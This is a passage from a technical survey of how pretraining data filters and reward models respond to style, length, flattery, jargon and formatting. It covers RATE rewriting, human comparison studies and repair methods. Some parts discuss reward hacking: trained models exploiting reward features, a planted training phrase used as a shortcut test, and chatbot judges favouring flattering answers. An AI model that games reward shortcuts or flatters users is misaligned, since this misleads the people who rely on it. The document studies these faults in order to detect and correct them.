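The first part is improvement that people would also reward, the second is what Llama adds, and the third is what the classifier adds in copying Llama. The experiment measured only the total, which was 0.30 for FineWeb-Edu. If people raised their scores by 0.10 on average and Llama by 0.25, for instance, half of that total would come from Llama and only 0.05 from the classifier, so better labels would be the main remedy. If Llama's scores rose no more than people's, the remedy would be a different classifier or embedding model.

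### Other comparisons with human ratings

A larger check was more favourable to the labeller. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) took 511 pages that Llama 3 had scored for FineWeb-Edu, with 100 at each level from 0 to 4 and the 11 available at level 5. Fifteen people scored the pages with the same rubric, with three people scoring each page. New scores from Llama 3.3 70B and a Mistral model matched the human scores well. Google's Gemma 3 tended to score about a point too high but was among the best at putting the pages in the right order.

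Several things could explain why this Llama model's scores looked less generous. Ali and colleagues didn't choose pages for their sensitivity to style. They also selected pages by an older model's scores and then collected new scores, which reduces the problem of picking pages because the labeller had overrated them. And they trained their raters, after some people in a pilot misunderstood the task despite having the written rubric. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz mention no such training, so a few of their students may have applied a different standard.

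Even among trained raters, the highest and lowest of the three scores were at least 3 points apart on 14 per cent of the pages. The raters came from the researchers' own lab, and some had co-written the paper. Most had degrees in computer science. Neither study specifically recruited schoolteachers, the obvious people to ask about school-level material.

Ali and colleagues also found that small classifiers adopt the scoring scale of the model that labelled their data, so a threshold of 3 keeps more pages with a classifier trained on Gemma's labels than with one trained on Llama's. They recommend keeping a fixed top percentage of pages instead. This corrects for a labeller that inflates every page's score equally, but not for one that inflates scores more for encyclopaedic prose, because that changes the ranking.

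Two other checks are harder to interpret. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people labelled 1,150 web documents in four categories, including education level. Averaged over the categories, each person agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people. This is the expected result if the models make fewer random mistakes than people, because a comparison between two people includes both people's mistakes. The average could also hide a bias in one category. For *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), two people reviewed the labels that GPT-4o mini had given to individual lines of FineWeb text, with kappas from 0.60 to 0.79. But they could see the model's label before deciding whether to correct it, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they have already been shown.

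Some developers use a stronger language model as the reference instead of people. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) judged their small annotation models by how closely they agreed with a leading commercial model. This comparison can't reveal the commercial model's own biases.

### Scoring presentation separately

Idahl and colleagues address a weakness of the FineWeb-Edu rubric: its single score mixes content with presentation. A score of 3 could mean a useful lesson in plain prose or a well-written page with little content. Their models label 18 properties of each document separately. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) scores German web text on only three properties, using the FineWeb-Edu prompt for educational quality and its own prompt for coherence and information value. Separate scores let designers see whether a page passed because of its contents, provided that the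 language model keeps the properties apart when it scores them.

With separate scores, researchers can also test which property helps a model trained on the data. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens selected by different scores, and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

| How the training text was selected | Average accuracy |
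|---|---|
| At random | 43.78% |
| FineWeb-Edu score | 45.76% |
| Readability | 45.89% |
| Cleanliness, such as correct formatting and few advertisements | 45.68% |

Selecting readable or clean text gave about the same improvement as selecting educational text. Readability even did slightly better on the general knowledge questions, where educational content should help most. So although FineWeb-Edu's benchmark gains are real, they don't show that the classifier recognises educational content. The comparison isn't conclusive, because readable pages may also tend to be educational, and Zhuang and colleagues kept the mix of sources fixed, which may have limited the educational filter's effect.

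Another option is to train the classifier on examples whose style doesn't match their substance. Turki and colleagues tried something similar with their multilingual filter. They contrasted trusted text with pages that a first classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, rather than with random web pages. These pages were typically fluent but of little use. For French, they found they needed either this change or a different cut-off to get the full benefit of training on many languages.

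For FineWeb-Edu, the equivalent would be to add Wikipedia-style versions of pages like the tea review to the filter's training data, with the low scores their content deserves. Llama could supply those scores only if it also gives the rewritten tea review a low score. Otherwise people would have to score the pages.

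## Measuring what a reward model responds to by rewriting text

Rewriting a text to change only its style usually changes other things too, so it isn't clear which change moved the score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for reward models. A language model rewrites each response to switch one feature, then rewrites the result to switch the feature back. The method compares the scores of these two rewrites and leaves out the original.

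### Why average scores mislead

The obvious way to test whether a reward model favours a feature is to sort existing responses by whether they have it and compare the averages:

naive difference = average score with the feature − average score without it

Suppose the feature is positive sentiment, and the negative responses in the collection also have more typos. The naive difference then includes the effect of the typos. A reward model that penalised typos but did not respond to sentiment would still seem to reward positive sentiment. Collecting more responses of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the effect of the typos.

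The right quantity is the average treatment effect, the mean change in score when one feature is switched and everything else is held fixed:

ATE = average of [R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, y(1) is a response with the feature, and y(0) is the same response without it. Comparing the two versions is difficult because a dataset contains only one of them.

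The average can also cover only part of the data. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers responses that already have the feature, and so measures what they would lose without it. The effect on the untreated (ATU) covers the others and measures what they would gain. The two can differ a lot. Cutting a long, careful answer in half may remove something the reader needs, while padding a short, complete answer may add nothing. The overall effect weights the two by how common each kind of response is:

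ATE = (share with the feature × ATT) + (share without it × ATU)

### Rewriting twice

A single perfect rewrite would supply the missing version, but actual rewrites are imperfect. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, with instructions such as "Adjust this response so it's {W}, but change *nothing* else", and it nearly always corrected typos as well. When they switched the sentiment of a set of responses and then switched it back, the scores didn't return to their original distribution, so the rewrites must have changed something besides sentiment.

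Write Re(y, 1) for response y rewritten to have the feature and Re(y, 0) for y rewritten to lack it. The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) calculates one difference per response:

if y has the feature: d = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

if y lacks the feature: d = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average of d over the responses with the feature estimates the ATT, the average over those without it estimates the ATU, and the average over all responses estimates the ATE. In each line, the version with the feature comes first. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so if it corrects typos, neither version has any.

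The paper illustrates the arithmetic with two film reviews. The feature is whether a review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. The researchers had added typos to the first review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Begins with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

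The three methods give these estimates of the effect of an opening vowel:

naive: −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4

single rewrite: the average of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0, which is −1.0

RATE: the average of −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, which is −0.05

The second review also shows a subtler side effect. GPT-4o changed its opening, "My girlfriend", to "An ex-girlfriend" so that it started with a vowel, and then to "My ex-girlfriend" so that it didn't. Adding "ex-" changed the meaning unintentionally, but both rewrites contain it, so it has little influence on the difference between their scores.

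### When the side effects don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. They also prove that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the number of responses halves the error.

The first assumption is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the score is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the chosen feature and on whatever the rewriter never changes, and the other depends on whatever the rewriter may change unintentionally. Under the first assumption, this other part has the same average in both rewrites. Because the parts are added, subtracting one average score from the other removes it and leaves only the effect of the feature.

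The first assumption fails if the rewriter corrects typos only when it makes a text more positive. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but deducts 2 points for typos, and every response in the collection has typos. A positive response keeps its typos when the rewriter makes it negative and loses them when the rewriter makes it positive again, so RATE attributes 2 points to positive sentiment. A negative response loses its typos in the first rewrite and doesn't regain them in the second, so RATE correctly finds no difference. If half the responses are positive, RATE estimates an average effect of 1 point, although the true effect is 0.

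The second assumption fails if the features interact. Suppose a reward model adds a point for positive sentiment, but only in text without typos, and every response again has typos. Switching the sentiment of these responses would not change their scores, so the true effect is 0. RATE compares versions with the typos corrected, so it estimates an effect of 1, which is correct only for text without typos.

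Rewriting can also remove information that a second rewrite can't restore. One of the paper's sample texts, a summary of a conversation about treating anxiety, scored 0.164. Rewritten to be less helpful, it became "There are pills and talking" and scored 0.047. GPT-4o could not recover the lost details, so when it tried to make the text helpful again, it wrote a request for more information, which scored 0.040. From this text alone, RATE would give the estimate that helpfulness slightly lowers the score. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a more believable estimate, that helpfulness raises the score by 0.117.

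Reber and colleagues say that the two assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the theorem is meant to show that imperfect rewrites can work. An auditor has to read the rewrites to check whether they work for a given feature.

### Tests with a known or nearly known answer

The team tested RATE by introducing misleading correlations into real data and gradually strengthening them. A good estimate should not change as the correlations get stronger.

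In the first test, which used the film reviews, the researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel and scored them with a public reward model called FsfairX. In the second, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured its response to length. Length should have very little effect on such a classifier, though nobody knows that the true effect is exactly zero. They built a series of datasets of about 9,000 reviews each, in which the link between length and sentiment ranged from none to complete, with every positive review long and every negative one short. In the third test, they measured how a reward model called ArmoRM responds to helpfulness as they made the helpful responses in the data increasingly complex.

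| Test | Expected effect | Naive | Single rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening vowel | About 0 | Increasingly negative | Increasingly negative | Near 0 |
| Length, sentiment classifier | About 0 | Changes strongly | Near 0, drifting downwards | Near 0, steady |
| Helpfulness | Positive and constant | Rises | Nearly constant | Nearly constant |

The naive method fails all three tests. The case for a second rewrite rests mostly on the first test, which suits RATE particularly well because GPT-4o corrects typos when rewriting in either direction, and they stay corrected, so this side effect cancels. A single rewrite did nearly as well in the other two tests. Still, an auditor seldom knows beforehand which side effects a rewriter will have, and the second rewrite is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

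### How much length bias is real

Developers widely believe that reward models favour long responses for their length alone, and some, like Reflection, correct for this with a length penalty. Much of the evidence consists of correlations between length and score in ordinary responses. *One Bias After Another*, a study of persistent biases in reward models (2026), reports rank correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.37 for models trained to have no length bias. But longer responses may also contain more useful content, so these correlations, like any naive comparison, can't show whether the models reward length itself.

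Reber and colleagues measured several leading reward models both ways. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller effects for sentiment. The researchers suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the naive method.

NCSOFT built one of the models, OffsetBias, to try to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. According to RATE, the improvement is smaller than it first appears, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. This could happen if the training examples that taught it to discount long responses were also mostly complex, though this is a guess.

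The two methods' length effects may not be directly comparable, because they are measured per switch from short to long, not per word, and the size of that switch may differ between the methods. In one of the paper's samples, the original answer lists "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives. GPT-4o lengthened the answer and then shortened it, but the shortened version still explains that point in a full sentence. If many rewrites are like this, RATE compares long responses with fairly long ones, and a reward model that adds a fixed amount per word will seem less biased toward length than it is. Dividing the average change in score by the average change in word count would make the two methods easier to compare.

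*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence of overcorrection. It re-examined a published correction for length bias on five reward models. The correction reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled responses to all the prompts in a benchmark. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now gave higher scores to shorter ones, and in three of those four the negative correlation was stronger than the positive one had been before the correction. Reward models are mostly used to compare responses to the same prompt, so the pooled result made a poor correction look successful.

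### Small changes that flip a preference

RATE gives an average over many responses. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a single comparison in which a reward model prefers one response to another, and look for small changes that would reverse that preference.

The method uses a list of 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and then edits the text around them, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. An edit that reverses the reward model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons that its edits reverse. The method found reversing edits to both responses in 69 per cent of comparisons from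 a dataset about harmlessness and 80 per cent from one about helpfulness, but in only 33 per cent from a third dataset with much longer responses. Two simpler ways of generating edits did so in no more than 26 per cent of comparisons on any dataset.

A flip rate, unlike a treatment effect, depends on how close the two responses' scores were before the edit. If an edit always lowers the preferred response's score by 1 point, it reverses every preference with a margin under 1 and none with a margin over 1, even though the reward model is equally sensitive to the edit in both cases.

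The edits also lack RATE's correction for side effects. Jiang and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to make the response better or worse overall, as well as in the named attribute. An edit labelled "verbosity" may therefore also remove useful content, and the flip rate for verbosity will include the effect of that loss.

Individual comparisons can still reveal differences that an average hides. Two of the reward models scored a refusal to give out private information about a phone number above a response that tried to find the number's owner. Edits that made the refusal less polite or less assertive reversed one model's ranking, while only edits involving sensitive information or informativeness reversed the other's. The second model therefore had a better basis for its ranking.

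In another example, inserting "the hell" into a refusal to help someone bet on dog fights raised the score from some models. As a quick test for this fault, Jiang and colleagues collected 110 similar cases. The worst of five reward models scored the rude version higher 75 per cent of the time, OffsetBias 30 per cent and the best model 15 per cent. The average effect of politeness on scores could be clearly positive and still hide cases like these.

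### Features missing from the list

Both methods need someone to name the features first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose them. The model reads two responses and describes in plain language what the reward model may have rewarded. A second language model then adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, the description passes, and the first model learns to produce more like it.

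On new pairs scored by FsfairX, 48 per cent of the best explainer's descriptions passed both checks, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o without this training and 21 per cent for explanations based on Jiang and colleagues' attributes. The last figure is low partly because a word like "verbosity" doesn't specify whether the model rewards more or less of it.

He and colleagues don't rewrite texts back, but requiring both checks gives some protection against the rewriter's unintended changes. If the rewriter tidies every text, and the reward model gives tidy text higher scores, the score will tend to rise whether the behaviour is added or removed. A behaviour with no effect would then pass the first check and fail the second. A behaviour with a small real effect could also fail the second check, so the test may miss some of these.

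For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the method found six suspicious preferences, including one for repeating the user's own details and another, which few auditors would have thought of, for adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. Further training on examples that discouraged these preferences raised the model's score on a test of resistance to such tricks from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain may have come from the extra training.

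### Applying the method to a data filter

RATE does not require the score to come from a reward model, as the test with the sentiment classifier shows. An auditor could use it on a pretraining filter by replacing R with the filter's score. For FineWeb-Edu, this would help separate the effect of Wikipedia style from the other effects of rewriting.

The choice between the ATT and the ATU depends on what a developer wants to know. A developer who worries that people will rewrite poor pages in an encyclopaedic style to get them into a training set needs the ATU, which measures how much that style would raise the scores of plain pages. A developer who wants to know how much the style raises the scores of encyclopaedic pages already in the dataset needs the ATT.

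A filter's designers also care about which pages get through. The auditor can replace the score with

K = 1 if the filter keeps the page, 0 if it rejects it

and the ATE becomes the change in the share of pages kept. But a threshold breaks the second assumption. Tidier grammar changes K only for pages near the threshold, and whether a page is near it depends partly on the feature under test. The result therefore describes tidied pages and may not hold for the web as it is. Reporting the effect on the score as well, and checking how many original pages lie near the threshold, would help.

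Some features can't be tested by rewriting text. GPT-3's filter seemed to favour politics over food, for example, but nobody can turn a recipe into an election report without changing anything else. Dialect is more promising, provided that people who speak it check the rewrites.

### Effects the designers wanted

Like other sensitivity measures, RATE can't show whether an effect was intended. Reber and colleagues expected helpfulness to raise ArmoRM's scores, and nobody would call that a bias. A penalty for complexity is harder to judge, because it is a fault in a reward model meant to recognise the most accurate explanation but may be right in one meant for a chatbot that talks to children. New human judgements of the same responses would show whether people also penalise complexity.

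Automated methods still have to separate faults from intended effects. He and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5, to help identify preferences that looked unrelated to quality, so the label "bias" partly reflects how that model judges responses. Developers must also make this distinction when they train on rewritten text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes using rewrites to teach a reward model which attributes should affect its scores and which should not, though it notes that the rewrites are imperfect counterfactuals.

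### From a score to a trained model

Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature will affect a language model trained with it. A standard result about reinforcement learning gives part of the answer. If training penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, the ideal outcome is

P_trained(y) ∝ P_start(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

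where P is the probability of giving response y to a certain prompt, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If two responses differ only in one feature, and the feature adds τ to the score, training multiplies the odds of the response that has it by e^(τ/β). With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.02, that is e^5, or about 148. An effect that looks negligible in an audit can therefore dominate the trained model's behaviour. The exponential also gives most weight to the responses where the effect is largest, which an average doesn't identify. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal.

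The starting model matters as well, because training can only amplify behaviour that the model already produces sometimes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can establish whether removing a bias will succeed. They construct cases that differ only in the starting model, with the same reward model, correction and test results. The correction works in one case and goes too far in another, while in others the trained model exploits a different feature instead. RATE adds rewritten responses to the test set, but these don't come from the trained model either, so it probably has the same limitation.

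They also produced such a shift in practice. They trained a small language model with a reward model and a length penalty, using four runs at each of three penalty strengths, one of them zero. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty barely changed either confidence or accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen partly because shorter answers left less room to work things out, but a check on length alone would have missed the drop whatever its cause.

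Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by using it to pick the best of many responses or in a short training run, with at least two different starting models. They would track length, stated confidence and flattery of the user, regardless of which one the correction targeted. An auditor could also run RATE again on the trained model's responses, because a side effect such as OffsetBias's apparent penalty for complexity might be larger or smaller there than on the original test set.

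## Comparing reward models with fresh human judgements

RATE can show that a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, but not whether people also prefer those answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared model scores with human judgements of the same pairs of answers. It also examined whether the labels in the models' training data rewarded the same features.

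### How the study worked

The study covered five features common in chatbots' writing: length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. It used 100 questions for each. The questions for length, lists and jargon were one sentence long and came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Those for flattery contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Those for vagueness were mostly about language-processing research, where a good answer needs specifics.

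GPT-4o answered every question, and the team used RATE to produce two versions of each answer, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair and could choose either version or a tie. Online workers judged four of the features, but three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions required specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was testing and could probably recognise the vague version, so their judgements are less independent. Excluding ties and three-way splits left 85 to 98 pairs per feature with a majority verdict.

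The team then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same preference data. They also asked three commercial chatbots (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to pick the better answer directly.

The rewrites sometimes changed more than the intended feature. In the paper's example for vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is ordinary prose. Reward models that favour lists might score a vague answer like this higher because of its layout. The instruction printed in the paper's appendix for turning lists back into prose is also a copy of the one for removing flattery, apparently by mistake. If the team had used that instruction, both versions would have been lists.

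### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair i, let m_i be 1 if the model scores the version with more of the feature higher, and 0 otherwise. Let h_i be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) × Σ m_i

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |m_i − h_i|

Skew is how often the model favours the feature, and miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority choose different answers. The human skew is the average of h_i. Neither measure depends on the size of the score difference, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 5.

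A model can have the same skew on a feature as people and still disagree with them about most of the answers that contain it. In an invented example, a model and a group of people judge 100 pairs of answers that differ in jargon.

| | People prefer jargon | People prefer plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Model prefers jargon | 5 | 25 |
| Model prefers plain language | 25 | 45 |

Both skews are 30 per cent, but miscalibration is 25 + 25 = 50 per cent. This could happen if people liked technical terms in answers to engineers and the model rewarded them in answers to beginners.

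It helps to know what miscalibration would be if the model's choices had nothing to do with people's. With a model skew of m and a human skew of h, it would be

m × (1 − h) + h × (1 − m)

which is 42 per cent in the example. The invented model therefore does worse than one that picked jargon at random 30 per cent of the time.

### Where models and people disagreed

On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The table's range for length follows from the two skews and the average.

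| Feature | How often reward models preferred it | How often people preferred it | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About as often | About 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 26–44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | About 41% |

The reward models favoured lists more than any other feature, but lists were also the feature on which they agreed most with people. So it isn't necessarily a mistake for a reward model to respond to a surface feature. For example, someone who asks about the benefits of exercise may find a numbered list easier to read, in which case a reward model is right to score the list higher.

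The reverse is true of jargon. The models chose the version with more jargon about half the time, so an auditor who looked only at the models would conclude that they were indifferent to it. The problem appears only when the auditor compares the models with people, who usually disliked jargon. The models' choices conflicted with people's over 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 49 per cent if the two had been unrelated, so the models apparently did not distinguish jargon that people welcomed from jargon that they disliked.

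The good result for lists should also be compared with chance. Two judges who each picked the list at random 89.5 per cent of the time would disagree on only 19 per cent of pairs. The reward models did slightly better than that, which is weak evidence that they can recognise the few questions where people prefer prose.

The three chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The chatbots also differed considerably from people on length and vagueness. Newer chatbots may behave differently, but a developer who had used these three to label preference data would have taught a reward model to favour flattery.

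However, agreement with people isn't always the goal. A reward model that matched the human majority on every pair would still score the flattering answer higher half the time. If the designers wanted honest answers, the human judgements would be biased labels.

### How much the people agreed with each other

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement between the three judges by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. If the judges had tossed coins, they would have been unanimous a quarter of the time, and the average would have been

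0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%

or a little lower if some of them had chosen "tie". The actual figures were 72 per cent for length, 74 for flattery, 77 for jargon, 81 for lists and 86 for vagueness. For length and flattery, then, the judges agreed no more than coin tosses would.

People generally preferred shorter answers. The majority chose the longer answer in only about a third of 89 pairs, which is too few to be chance. But the study's data aren't enough to tell reliably which pairs were the exceptions. If each pair had the same 33.7 per cent chance of a majority for the longer answer, a second panel of three people would disagree with the first on 45 per cent of pairs, slightly more than the reward models did. For length and flattery, the difference in skew between the reward models and people is therefore better evidence than the conflict rate. That difference is 26 percentage points for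 length but small for flattery, so the study gives little reason to think these reward models handle flattery worse than people do.

### From training labels to the models' scores

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a collection of preference data. The researchers examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent, which is reliably different from an even split only if it is based on about 500 pairs or more.

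They also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with preferences on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. They conclude that training may turn slight imbalances in the labels into an exaggerated reliance on these features.

Most of the training labels are not human preferences, although the paper describes them that way. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who or what judged the pairs in the collection.

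| Judge | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |

Even the last row overstates the human contribution, because the Skywork team ordered 6,709 of those pairs by a rule that prefers a refusal for a harmful request and a helpful reply for a harmless one. People's helpfulness ratings determined the order of the remaining 7,221 pairs, or 9 per cent of the collection. The reward models in the study used a revised version of the collection, so the exact shares may differ.

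The preference for lists in the training data could therefore come largely from ArmoRM. The Skywork team suspected this labeller of bias because it often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones, so they lowered the small model's scores by hand. If ArmoRM also overrated lists or jargon, the new reward models may have learned the same bias.

The figures don't establish amplification either, because skew turns a small preference into a large percentage. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of

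ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 points

A reward model that learned exactly this would add 0.64 points for a list. In pairs that differed in nothing else, the answer with the list would always score higher, giving a skew of 100 per cent without any amplification. To detect amplification, one would compare the average difference in scores with 0.64. Even that comparison would be rough, because the answers in the training pairs differ in many other ways.

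The correlations have a similar problem, because a reward model produces the same result every time, whereas the judgements of a three-person panel are noisy, which pulls their correlations towards zero. The two averages also have opposite signs, so the models can't be amplifying the preferences of the people in this study. For a single feature, a correlation based on about 90 pairs has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so −0.12 would be compatible with no relationship, while +0.36 would not.

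The labels may not have been the main cause. The chatbots acting as judges showed some of the same preferences, though nobody had trained them on this collection to score answers. The reward models may have inherited part of their behaviour from the language models they were built on. A direct test would be to remove training pairs until answers with lists or jargon won half the time, retrain from the same starting point, and measure the skew again.

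### Repair by adding examples

To make the reward models agree more with people, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them further on new pairs of answers. They found existing pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept that answer as the rejected one. This produced between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per feature.

Average conflict fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test in which the better answer is known, hardly changed. The improvement was uneven, as these changes in percentage points show.

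| Feature | Change in skew | Change in conflict | 95% interval for conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The intervals were calculated as if the results before and after the repair came from separate sets of pairs. Comparing the two results for each pair would probably narrow the intervals and might settle whether length improved.

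The slight increases for flattery and lists could be chance, but they are what one would expect from this kind of repair. The reward models already favoured lists about as often as people did, so training them on examples in which lists always lose makes them favour lists less often than people do.

A less crude fix would be to have people judge the new pairs, so that jargon is preferred where readers want it. This needn't cost much, since the study paid its online workers a dollar per judgement, or about $300 for the 100 pairs on each feature.

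GPT-4o wrote both the training examples and the test pairs, following the same instructions, so the repaired models may have learned to recognise its way of adding jargon and might do less well on jargon written by people. Testing them on answers that people had written in both styles would show whether the repair also works on human writing.

### Other ways to repair a reward model

Several other teams have changed the training data, the training procedure or the finished model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* adds examples of what should matter instead of what shouldn't. A language model lists the relevant qualities for each question, such as accuracy, and writes versions of an answer that are better or worse in one of them. The method, called Crome, also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score both equally. If d is the difference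 between their scores, the loss for such a pair is

−½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

which is smallest when d is zero. Since neither answer addresses the question, any difference in scores must come from something other than relevance, such as length or tone.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculate the score from only one. Training discourages the unused part from containing anything that predicts preferences. To test this method, called CausalRM, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. On test data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, accuracy was 11.4 points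 lower for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM than without the planted phrase.

It isn't clear why CausalRM works here. The planted phrase predicts the training labels, so a method that separates what predicts preferences from what doesn't should put the phrase in the part used for scoring. The benefit may come mostly from a limit on how much information that part can hold, since an earlier method with a similar limit but no second part lost only 4.0 points. If so, CausalRM may give less protection against a shortcut that predicts the labels more strongly than real quality does.

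*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original training pairs but gives some of them less weight. During training, it repeatedly compares the score of each preferred answer with the score of a version in which fixed rules have neutralised the formatting, wordiness or tone. If the change greatly reduces or reverses the answer's lead, the pair counts for less in the next update. When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, the reward model did worse than with no weighting, because it had not yet learned the shortcuts that the comparisons were supposed to detect.

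Two methods use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with formatting and one without. They found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting and, without retraining the reward model, switched them off whenever it scored an answer.

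*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes using the same tool to detect rewordings that reverse a reward model's preference without changing the meaning. For one Llama-based model, a detector using these features identified such paraphrases with 94.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.9 per cent for a detector using the raw internal activity. A learned correction to the scores restored the right preference for only 20.5 per cent of the paraphrased pairs, but for 81.3 per cent of pairs altered by adding stock phrases, such as a claim that the answer is safe.

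| Method | What it changes | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Crome | Training examples | RewardBench accuracy up from 81.2% to 87.8% |
| CausalRM | Internal structure of the reward model | Accuracy on unfamiliar dialogue data up from 59.7% to 62.3% |
| DynaCF | Weight of each training pair | RM-Bench Hard accuracy up from 41.3% to 50.0% for a small model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one |
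| SteerRM | Internal features active during scoring | RM-Bench Hard accuracy up 7.3 points on average |

These gains come from different tests and models, so they can't be ranked. In RM-Bench Hard, the correct answer is plainly presented and the wrong one has richer formatting. Guessing between the two would score 50 per cent, so DynaCF raised the small model from worse than guessing to the level of guessing.

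A reward model could also improve on these pairs by learning to penalise formatting. It would then do worse on the benchmark's Easy pairs, where the correct answer has the richer formatting. DynaCF's accuracy on the Easy pairs fell only from 91.3 to 91.1 per cent for the small model, which suggests a real improvement. Sun and colleagues report that SteerRM preserved overall accuracy. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench is the average of the Easy, Normal and Hard results, so if it stayed level, Easy and Normal together must have lost about as much as Hard gained.

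Benchmarks can also have shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that predict the correct answers in RewardBench 2. In the safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly. In the Focus section, the rejected answers were typically long and heavily formatted. A repair that overcorrects for length could therefore raise a reward model's score on Focus, even if people would have preferred some of the longer answers. Fresh human judgements of pairs that differ only in length would reveal the overcorrection.

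### Shortcuts that nobody named

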